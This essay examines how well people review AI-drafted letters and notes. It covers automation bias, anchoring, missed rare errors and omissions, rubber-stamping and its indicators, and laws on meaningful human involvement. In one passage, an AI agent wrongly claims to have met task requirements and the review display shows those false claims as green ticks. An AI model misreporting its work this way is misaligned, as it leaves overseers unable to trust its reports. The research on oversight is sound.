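The second study gave people a much better chance to check the AI's work. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's written answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also had a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

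People were on average more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer.

Something similar could easily happen with a grievance letter. The reviewer checks the date of the refusal, the policy clause and Ms Hall's quotation, and finds all three correct. She then feels sure of the whole letter, including its finding that the manager is more credible than the employee, although none of her checks concerned credibility.

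Some of that extra confidence is reasonable. Errors in a draft often share a cause, so three correct statements are some evidence, though weak, that the rest is sound, and the rise in confidence alone doesn't prove that participants were biased. Still, the study shows that 20 minutes of research, with money at stake, can leave people more confident in a wrong answer than they were before.

Anchoring may have contributed too. Ten other people answered the same questions with web search alone and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored below 60%. Seeing the answers seems to have brought nearly everyone close to the AI's score. This would help weak reviewers but hold back excellent ones, though ten people are too few to be sure.

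### Errors that are rare

A reviewer may look carefully at every draft and still miss errors because she hardly ever finds one. In a classic study, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find what they are looking for stop searching sooner.

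The tendency to miss rare targets differs from complacency, which concerns how closely people monitor a system they trust. The searchers in Wolfe's experiment had no automated aid to trust, and airport security staff face the same problem when they check suitcases packed by people.

The effect complicates the earlier calculation of how long to check a draft, because Lijo's model assumes that the average time needed to find an error is the same however rare errors are. Suppose a better AI model reduces the error rate from 10% to 1%, and the rarity of errors doubles the average time it takes to find one, from 20 minutes to 40. With the same costs as before, the best checking time is 16 minutes, and 0.67% of letters go out with an error, twice the 0.33% with the worse model.

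The doubling is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of rarity on people reading letters. Searching a picture takes seconds and uses quite different skills from reading. If the effect extends to prose, many of the experiments here make reviewers look better than they would be at work, because the material they checked contained errors so often. About 22% of the drafts that Biro's doctors read contained errors, as did 25% of the answers in Recchia and colleagues' studies.

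### What the draft leaves out

Even a reviewer with no bias towards the AI and no preconceptions about the case can fail to notice that a draft leaves out a witness, because nothing in the text indicates the omission.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI tools that listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. It reports that 1.47% of the sentences in such notes contained invented material, and that the notes left out something important from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Assessors classed 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

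An invention therefore looks more dangerous than an omission, but the omission rate is a percentage of sentences in the transcript, which is usually much longer than the note, while the invention rate is a percentage of sentences in the note. If a consultation produces 200 sentences of transcript and 30 of notes (invented lengths), the rates imply about 1.2 major omissions and 0.2 major inventions. The reviewer would then face about six times as many major omissions as major inventions, and she is less likely to notice the omissions. O'Kane and colleagues also report that AI tools omitted less than clinicians did when writing notes themselves, so the problem existed before AI.

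One participant in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said they could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Others worried that it had missed better sources. A head of department is in much the same position when they can confirm every quotation in a letter but don't know whether the investigator interviewed everyone who mattered.

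### Fluent text and reassuring displays

People also tend to treat text that is easy to read as more likely to be true. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour stood out from the background. Good grammar and a confident, orderly argument may have a similar effect in AI drafts. Unlike automation bias, this effect would apply equally to a well-written letter by a human.

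The consultants who were faster but more often wrong with GPT-4 are a possible example. One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs*, a post by one of the researchers, explains that the team deliberately looked for a task on which the AI would give a wrong but convincing answer, which was difficult because the AI was good at most of the tasks they considered. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the lead author, told MIT Sloan that even highly skilled workers could not easily tell which tasks suited the AI.

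However, the experiment does not show that fluency caused the mistakes. The consultants might have accepted the same wrong answer in clumsy prose, because they trusted the AI or anchored on the first solution they saw. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show one group of reviewers an error in polished prose and another group the same error in clumsy prose. Shao cautioned that researchers had yet to properly test the persuasive effect of fluent AI text, and that still seems right.

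Reviewers can also mistake a sensible method for a correct result. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants caught 39% of wrong answers when an agent's work was summarised as a flowchart of its steps, and 65% when the summary listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary covered different tasks. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A grievance letter that describes interviews, documents and a careful weighing of the evidence could reassure a reviewer in the same way.

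For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list that had worked best. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

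| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a gain of two correct judgements out of 48. Both came from accepting right answers, and participants caught no more errors than before. They found errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but also became more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

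The ticks may be partly to blame because they were based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a tick. With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Still, an office should not judge a reviewing tool by how confident its users feel. Busy managers would probably like green ticks beside the paragraphs of a letter, whether or not the ticks helped them find mistakes.

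### Evidence against a general automation bias

People do not believe everything a machine tells them. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three Dutch experiments in which people did not follow advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

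The second experiment, whose participants were not officials, did find selective adherence. Participants followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype about the person concerned, whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had used an algorithm in wrongly accusing parents, many from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud.

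These results are good evidence that people do not defer especially to machines, but they do not show that people review machine output well, because someone can defer too much to algorithms and experts alike. For example, a head of department might approve a wrong letter to an employee whether an AI or a human investigator drafted it. She would have no automation bias in this sense, but the employee would still receive the letter with its errors.

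Officials may also behave differently from people in flight simulators. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found surprisingly little about automation bias. They did find some evidence that officials follow an algorithm selectively, when it confirms what they already suspect, which they call the "just like I thought" phenomenon. This is closer to confirmation bias than to blind trust. It suggests that a manager who already doubts a complaint may scrutinise a draft upholding it more closely than one rejecting it. But the lack of research on officials does not show that they are immune to automation bias, which Zerilli and colleagues regard as a serious risk in government.

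The effect also varies with how much people know about AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on using AI could therefore leave staff more trusting of it than no course would. The consultants who received a brief introduction to prompting and were right only 60% of the time fit that pattern, though they were one group doing one task.

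In real clinics, doctors reject most AI drafts. Hu and colleagues describe hospital pilots in which staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafted replies. In one pilot, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that staff in live pilots used few drafts and edited almost all of those before sending them.

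These doctors plainly did not approve every draft. But a doctor may reject a draft because it is too long or sounds wrong, and may edit another heavily without noticing that it names the wrong medicine. Showing that review works in these pilots would require reporting how many serious errors were in the drafts that doctors used and how many remained in the replies they sent.

O'Kane and colleagues cite one study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which 63.6% contained a clinically significant error before human review and 7.8% did afterwards. If the two figures cover comparable notes, review removed these errors from about seven in eight of the notes that had them. This is the best result for human review among the studies here, and it is hard to reconcile with any claim that people cannot check automated text.

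The errors in the speech recognition study were probably easier to catch. Speech recognition tries to reproduce what someone said, so a wrong word often makes the sentence odd, and a clinician who was there may remember what she said. A language model that summarises a conversation can leave out a symptom and still produce a sensible note. O'Kane and colleagues report that simulation studies of AI-written notes still find consequential errors, and that omissions may be especially hard to spot. Even in the speech recognition study, about one note in 13 still had a serious error after review.

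The reviewer's existing knowledge may explain much of the difference between these results. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But when people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination did better than either alone.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from an earlier study in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. They concluded that participants may have succeeded largely by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, so the extra questioning did not necessarily cause the errors. But the analysis gives little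 support to the idea that reviewers can make up for not knowing a case by questioning the model.

### From experiments to office letters

There seems to be no experiment in which managers or investigators checked AI-drafted grievance letters or appraisals against a file. Biro's study of patient messages is probably the closest, since doctors read short, finished letters addressed to individuals and could change anything in them. The doctors missed errors in the AI drafts, but no comparison group reviewed human-written replies containing the same errors, so the study does not show how much their misses were due to AI having written the drafts.

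Confirmation bias and anchoring are the most likely to carry over to offices, because they require only that someone sees a conclusion before examining the evidence, as most reviewers of a draft do. The difficulty of finding omissions should carry over too, because the reviewer of a personnel file, like the reviewer of a medical record, has to know what should be there. The flight simulator results are a weaker guide to how large the effect is in offices, because a pilot has to notice changing gauges while doing other things, whereas a letter stays the same however long the reviewer takes.

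An investigator who interviewed the witnesses can check the letter against her own memory, much as a clinician can when correcting the notes of a consultation she attended. This helps less if she already believed the draft's mistaken account of the case. A head of department who knows only the letter is more like Recchia and colleagues' participants, who had no expertise in the questions and ended up right in about 38% of the cases where the model had been wrong. Her own rate could be higher, because she knows more about workplaces than they knew about Lojban, or lower, because the errors may be much rarer and the file much longer.

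Many of these studies used models that companies have since replaced. This affects research on error rates more than research on human psychology, but it affects both. Newer models may make fewer obvious mistakes, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used GPT-5 in their third study, and participants still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

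The largest gap in the evidence is how often reviewers catch unsupported judgements. The experiments could count missed errors because each question had a known answer or the researchers knew which drafts were faulty, but nobody can look up whether a manager's account was more credible than an employee's. Researchers could still ask experienced investigators to agree on findings that a given file could not justify, put those findings into draft letters and count how many reviewers object. This would measure how well reviewers check the findings, the part of a grievance letter that matters most to the person who receives it.

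## When human review becomes a formality

An employee who receives a signed letter cannot tell from the signature whether anyone reviewed it. The signer may be an investigator who reviewed the draft badly, comparing it with her interview notes but overlooking a misquotation. The signer may also be a head of department who would have signed whatever the quotation said, and so did not review the letter.

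A reviewer rubber-stamps a draft when they would have approved it almost regardless of what it said. Even an inattentive manager would presumably notice some errors, such as a letter addressed to the wrong employee.

### A test for rubber-stamping

The definition suggests asking whether the reviewer would also have approved a materially different draft. Suppose the model drafts a letter rejecting the complaint of the employee whose manager twice refused her leave, and the head of department signs it. If the head of department would also have signed a letter the model drafted from the same file that upheld the complaint and recommended a formal warning for the manager, her signature adds nothing to the rejection letter.

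The imagined draft must be one that the evidence rules out. A careful reviewer could approve either a reminder about tone or an offer of mediation, since both may be proportionate, but she could not properly approve a letter that gave the wrong date for the refusal or reported that Ms Hall had heard the remark.

Reviewers can rubber-stamp a letter that is sound, whereas over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong. An office with a very accurate model can therefore rubber-stamp often and still let few errors through. This becomes a problem when the model changes or an unusual case arrives.

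Rubber-stamping also comes in degrees. Let *s* be the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer rejects or corrects, *f* the share of sound drafts that she rejects, and *q* the share of all drafts that are wrong. Among the drafts she approves as they stand, the share that is wrong is

*q*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)]

If one draft in ten is wrong and the reviewer rejects 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of sound ones, about 2.3% of the drafts she approves are wrong. If she rejects 20% of both, 10% of the drafts she approves are wrong, the same share as before her review. Whenever she rejects wrong and sound drafts at the same rate (*s* = *f*), her approval gives no information about whether a draft is wrong.

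The same person can review one part of a letter and rubber-stamp another. A head of department might check every date but accept any finding on credibility. She can also be strict only with drafts that go against her employer. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a relevant experiment. The European Commission's research centre gave some of 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and the other was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. A manager with that attitude might stop every draft that admits fault and sign every draft that rejects a complaint, so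 her review would protect the employer but be a formality for most of the people who complain.

### What the usual indicators miss

An office cannot observe what a reviewer would have done with a different draft, so it counts what it can: overrides, minutes and edits.

Regulators have paid a lot of attention to the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change in substance. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarised existing guidance as meaning that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes British and European guidance under which decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

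However, the override rate is likely to be low both when the system drafts well and when the reviewer doesn't check the drafts. The table shows three invented offices, each with 1,000 drafts.

| | Careful reviewer | Absent reviewer | Arbitrary reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong drafts caught | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| Sound drafts rejected | 0 | 0 | 196 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% | 20% |
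| Wrong letters issued | 2 | 182 | 16 |

The careful and absent reviewers have the same override rate, but the absent reviewer's office issues 91 times as many wrong letters as the careful reviewer's. The arbitrary reviewer looks the most independent of the three because they reject a fifth of all drafts, yet their office still issues eight times as many wrong letters as the careful reviewer's.

A target for overrides would therefore be a mistake, because the easiest way to meet it is to reject sound letters. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates, and that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The ICO's 2019 position was more sensible than the word "routinely" alone suggests. *ICO blog post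 on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), from the law firm blog Data Protection Report, says the concern arises when reviewers routinely agree with the output *and* cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed it. On that reading, a low override rate is a reason to look further but does not by itself prove that review has become a formality.

Time per case is better evidence that review has become a formality, but only when it is very short. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process dealt with routine, low-cost tests. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, even for a routine test. Ascher and Lewis describe the American plan to rescind regulations with AI,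 which called for 0.01 seconds of review per public comment.

A long review time proves much less, since a letter can stay open on a screen while its reviewer is at lunch. A fairly short review may still be adequate. For example, an investigator who interviewed the witnesses last week might need only four minutes to notice that the letter omits one of them.

Counting edits has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure how much each edit matters. A manager may change 15% of the words by rewriting the opening and softening the closing without touching a finding, yet inserting "not" into one sentence can reverse the outcome. An office would learn more by counting changes to facts, findings and remedies.

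Written records of human review help if someone reads them. The ICO's audit guide *Human review* recommends logging what reviewers do to challenge or override a system and what they considered in reaching the final decision. But a reviewer in a hurry can fill in such a log as automatically as she signs the letter, and she can now ask a model to write the entry.

The change in the override rate when drafts get worse is more informative. The rate equals *qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*, so it changes by (*s* − *f*) times any increase in the error rate. Suppose an office discovers that its prompt left out half the emails for one month, which raised the error rate by 20 percentage points. The careful reviewer's override rate should have risen by about 18 points, the absent reviewer's by less than two, and the arbitrary reviewer's not at all.

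In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault had made a screening tool display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval, so they were not rubber-stamping. They also had information about the family that did not come from the score, while a head of department who has only the letter has no such separate information.

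### How an office drifts into it

Nobody has to decide that review should be a formality. It can develop from a series of reasonable-looking changes, beginning with volume.

At the earlier figure of 68 minutes per grievance letter, a reviewer can check 26 letters in a 30-hour week and misses a wrong one about once every 11 or 12 weeks. If AI drafting lets the office send her 120 letters a week, she has 15 minutes for each and, on the same assumptions, misses between five and six wrong ones every week. The number of letters she checks rises less than fivefold, while the number of wrong letters she misses rises about 65-fold.

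The manager who bought the tool promised savings, so targets then make the new pace permanent. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax data and sent them debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number issued. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that under such pressure, accepting the output is a rational response to the workplace as well as a mental bias. The article is an opinion piece, but Robodebt fits its argument well.

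Disagreement also takes more work than agreement. The UK Home Office has a tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should prioritise. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 indicate that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. The rule is justifiable because an unexplained override may be arbitrary or prejudiced. But if a reviewer has 15 minutes per case and an explanation takes ten, rejecting a recommendation leaves her five minutes for the rest of the review. Requiring a short reason for either choice would at least remove this difference in work.

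The EDPS notes that operators may also hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves right. A manager who signs a wrong AI letter has followed the normal procedure, but she has to explain herself if she replaces it with her own letter and that is wrong.

Over time, reviewers get worse at the task. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people monitoring a machine that took over their work because it was supposed to do that work better. Spatola reports from his own research that people who used systems that gave direct answers came to rely on them, and then became less able to notice even obvious errors. An investigator who has written 200 outcome letters may recognise a weak finding at once, but a successor who has only approved such letters has had much less practice in working out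 what a finding needs.

Finally, the office spreads responsibility over several people. The investigator assumes that the head of department will read the letter closely, the head assumes that the investigator already has, and the human resources officer assumes that both did. If three reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, one error in eight gets past all of them. If each checks less carefully because of the others and catches only 10%, almost three-quarters get through, which is worse than having a single reviewer who catches half.

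### Reviewers who could not say no

Poland's public employment offices show several of these causes at once. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories from data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person received. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but the EDPS describes heavy workloads, poor training and no clear rules on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared questions from higher authorities.

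The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers changed fewer than 1% of the algorithm's classifications. An excellent algorithm could produce the same figure, as the three invented offices show. Here the figure is stronger evidence that review was a formality, because there is separate evidence that advisers lacked the time to review a classification and, in some offices, the permission to change it.

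The most useful recent evidence comes from recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reviewed employers that use automated hiring tools and reports that most believed the tools only supported their managers' decisions. Managers had to view candidates' scores on a screen and manually select who went forward. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying on the scores when applications piled up, and the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' responses.

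The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks job candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The successful candidates receive a genuine review, but the ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

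His average review time would hide this. If he spends 20 minutes on each of ten green candidates and three seconds on each of 90 red ones, his average is just over two minutes, even though the red candidates most needed someone to question the score. An office that drafts grievance outcomes could easily develop a similar pattern. A letter that upholds a complaint costs money or embarrasses a manager, so a senior person reads it, but a letter that rejects one creates no work and may be sent without that check.

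Officials may be more or less likely to rubber-stamp an AI draft than a score or category. An official who accepts a score may still have to write the reasons for the decision, and may discover while writing that she has none, whereas an AI draft supplies the reasons for her. But two pages of prose give an attentive reader many more chances to notice something odd than a red label does. In the hospital pilots described earlier, staff used at most a fifth of the AI-drafted replies, so they were not rubber-stamping drafts wholesale, but the pilots do not show how carefully staff checked the drafts they used.

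### What the law asks of the reviewer

The main legal idea is meaningful human involvement, which means that a person must have the authority, information and time to change an outcome, and must actually consider it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. The word "solely" has caused most of the difficulty.

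A requirement for human review is easiest to apply when no human took part in the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over the suspension and deactivation of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, following a complaint by 171 French drivers. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports the authority's finding that Uber's systems blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings without any human involvement. Uber intends to appeal. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*. It also told Reuters that its current policies include human reviews and a way to dispute suspensions, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

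Cases are harder to judge when a person was present but did little. Drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its staff had examined the cases, and a district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at what the staff had contributed, not just whether they were part of the procedure, and found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the district court treated automatic deductions from a driver's earnings as automated decisions.

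SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans, and it argued that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, an AI draft might count as the decision if the head of department draws strongly on it. The analogy is uncertain because the ruling concerned a calculated probability about a person's ability to pay, while a draft letter contains many statements, some of which merely repeat the file.

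Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles from 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in more circumstances if they apply safeguards. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

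The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists what such involvement requires. The table applies each criterion to a head of department who receives an AI-drafted grievance letter but not the file.

| A reviewer should | Head of department with only the letter |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Satisfied if she reads it before the office sends it |
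| Be able to influence the outcome | Satisfied if the office would really hold the letter back |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Satisfied on paper, doubtful if every change needs a director's consent |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Depends on the office |
| Take into account the relevant data and factors | Not satisfied, because she has not seen the evidence |

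The ICO also gives an example of an employer's warning about lateness. A clocking-in system flags the employee, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue the warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement. A manager who read only a well-written letter about the data would have a much weaker claim to meaningful involvement.

Reviewers should meet the criteria for every decision about a person, and the organisation should keep a record of how they were involved. The ICO says that occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions without a reviewer. If the drafts contain significant decisions, a good track record may therefore not justify auditing only a sample, as argued earlier, because any decision outside the sample would probably count as automated.

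In the UK, that would not automatically make the letter unlawful. The employer would have to tell the employee about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The limits are tighter if the decision relies on special category data, which includes information about health, religion and trade union membership. An automated decision is then allowed only with explicit consent, or under a contract or legal authority combined with a condition of substantial public interest. Many grievance files contain such information, so an employer that lets review lapse could break the law in the cases where a mistake does most harm.

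This guidance is not final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and that the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still calls its products on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

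Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include evaluating workers' performance and making decisions on promotion and dismissal. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. A supplier may well argue that its product is exempt because it only words a decision that a manager has already made.

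In California, privacy rules that take effect on 1 January 2027 will require businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions, including discipline and dismissal. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. People will also have rights of access and, with exceptions, a right to opt out. A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision, as National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* explains. A California law of September 2026 deals with firing decisions that rest on AI alone.

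### Where a signed draft falls

Most of these laws divide decisions into those a machine made and those a person made. In *Automation bias in public administration*, Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue from law and psychology that this division is untenable, and AI drafting supports their argument. For example, the same grievance letter might come about in three different ways.

- The model proposes an outcome and writes the letter, and the head of department signs without reading the file.
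- The model proposes an outcome, and the head of department reads some of the evidence and agrees.
- The manager decides to reject the complaint before anyone has weighed the evidence, and tells the model to write the reasons.

If the head of department signs the letter without reading it, the decision is solely automated under the ICO's criteria. But the letter carries a name, and the employee has no way to know whether that person read it. Most employers in the ICO's recruitment review believed their managers were making the decisions until the regulator examined the evidence. An employee who has only one letter is much less able to find out whether a person made the decision.

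Partial reading is harder to classify. The ICO's criteria refer to the relevant data, but a reviewer might look at 20 of 200 pages and honestly believe that she had seen what mattered. For a document like this, neither the Amsterdam rulings nor SCHUFA settles how much evidence a reviewer must examine before her involvement becomes meaningful.

When the manager decides first, the rules on automated decisions probably do not apply, because a person chose the outcome. Yet the letter describes a weighing of evidence that never took place. If the reasons it gives are wrong, the employee will spend her appeal disputing reasons that played no part in the decision.

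American administrative law is better suited to this last problem, because courts ask whether an agency considered the matter and gave its real grounds. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that rubber-stamps an AI-drafted rule has given up its duty to deliberate, and risks a finding that its stated reasons were "contrived". They cite an appeal court's warning that officials who depend on badly skewed staff summaries may fail to consider public comments as the law requires. An AI summary could be skewed in the same way. An agency would also have to explain how it chose and prompted the model and validated the output. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. It concerns federal rule-making, so an employee of a private company could not rely on it, though she may have a claim under unfair-dismissal law.

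Under the UK rules, an employer that admits a decision was automated owes the employee an explanation and a way to contest it. This creates an awkward incentive to add a nominal human signature and claim that these rules require neither. The claim is wrong if the signer did not meaningfully review the decision, but someone has to prove that the review was inadequate.

A rule can avoid the problem by covering decisions that a computer program merely informs, as Australia's new disclosure duty will from 10 December 2026. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that a program may be covered if it is a key factor in a person's decision, and the law firm lists AI-assisted employee assessments as a possible example. However, the duty is modest. The organisation must describe the practice in its privacy policy, which tells an employee little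 about the particular letter she received.

The EDPS suggests that organisations presume a decision is automated where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would treat the system as if it acted alone and design its oversight accordingly. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. A legal presumption might require the employer to show that someone considered the evidence. This would burden honest reviewers with record-keeping and would sometimes cast doubt on an investigator who knew the case well enough not to need the file. It still seems fair for decisions on discipline or dismissal, because the employee has only the decision letter, while the employer can keep records of who opened which documents.

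### Can requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that requiring oversight can itself do harm. Governments that worry an algorithm is inaccurate or too rigid permit it anyway, on condition that a person checks each output. According to Green, most research shows that people cannot do this reliably. The algorithm's faults therefore remain, while the requirement reassures people who might otherwise have objected to its use.

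He also applies this to the strictest policies, which call for "meaningful" oversight. None of those he surveyed defined the term. The ICO's draft criteria now address part of his complaint, but he also argues that the usual elements of such oversight do not work well. People with authority to override often do so in the wrong cases, and neither explanations nor instructions to consider all the evidence reliably stop them from accepting wrong answers. The five criteria in the ICO's table are close to those elements, so an office could satisfy all of them and still miss many errors.

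Green's best example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as its score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score can improve sentencing only by making a difference, so judges have no reason to use it if they may do so only when it makes none. An employer faces a similar question when it says that a model helped with a grievance decision but did not influence the result. The employer has a better answer than the court did, because a model can save time on the wording without affecting the finding, but only if someone made the finding first.

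Green also thinks that oversight rules let officials and suppliers promote an algorithm's strengths while avoiding responsibility for its errors, since the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but answered critics by calling it only a second opinion that a person would review.

Defenders of human review have a strong argument that imperfect review is worth keeping, since a reviewer who catches half of the errors spares half of the people those errors would have harmed. The Allegheny staff corrected mistakes even though their procedure made overrides harder. A named reviewer also gives the employee someone to question and appeal to, whereas a fully automated letter may leave her with only an inbox to write to.

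The reply is right about an organisation that will use the model in any case. It does not answer Green where the promise of review is the reason for using the model. Suppose that letters written by hand contain a serious error 2% of the time and AI drafts 10% of the time, and that the employer would not adopt AI without a reviewer. She catches half of the errors, so 5% of letters go out wrong. She has prevented five wrong letters in every hundred, and the employees are still worse off than before. If *h* is the error rate by hand, reviewed drafts are more accurate only if

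*s* > 1 − *h*/*q*

With these figures, she would have to catch more than 80% of errors. If the model erred in only 3% of drafts, catching more than a third would be enough. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and ignores the value of faster letters, but it shows that the disagreement depends on how often the model errs and what share of those errors reviewers catch. Green's argument weakens as models improve and as reviewers get better at finding errors. It is strongest where an employer knows neither rate and cites the signature as its safeguard.

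An appeal protects the employee only if the person who hears it starts from the evidence and can reach a different result. A head of department who signed the letter without reading the file is a poor judge of a complaint about it, because upholding the complaint would mean admitting that she had not read the file.

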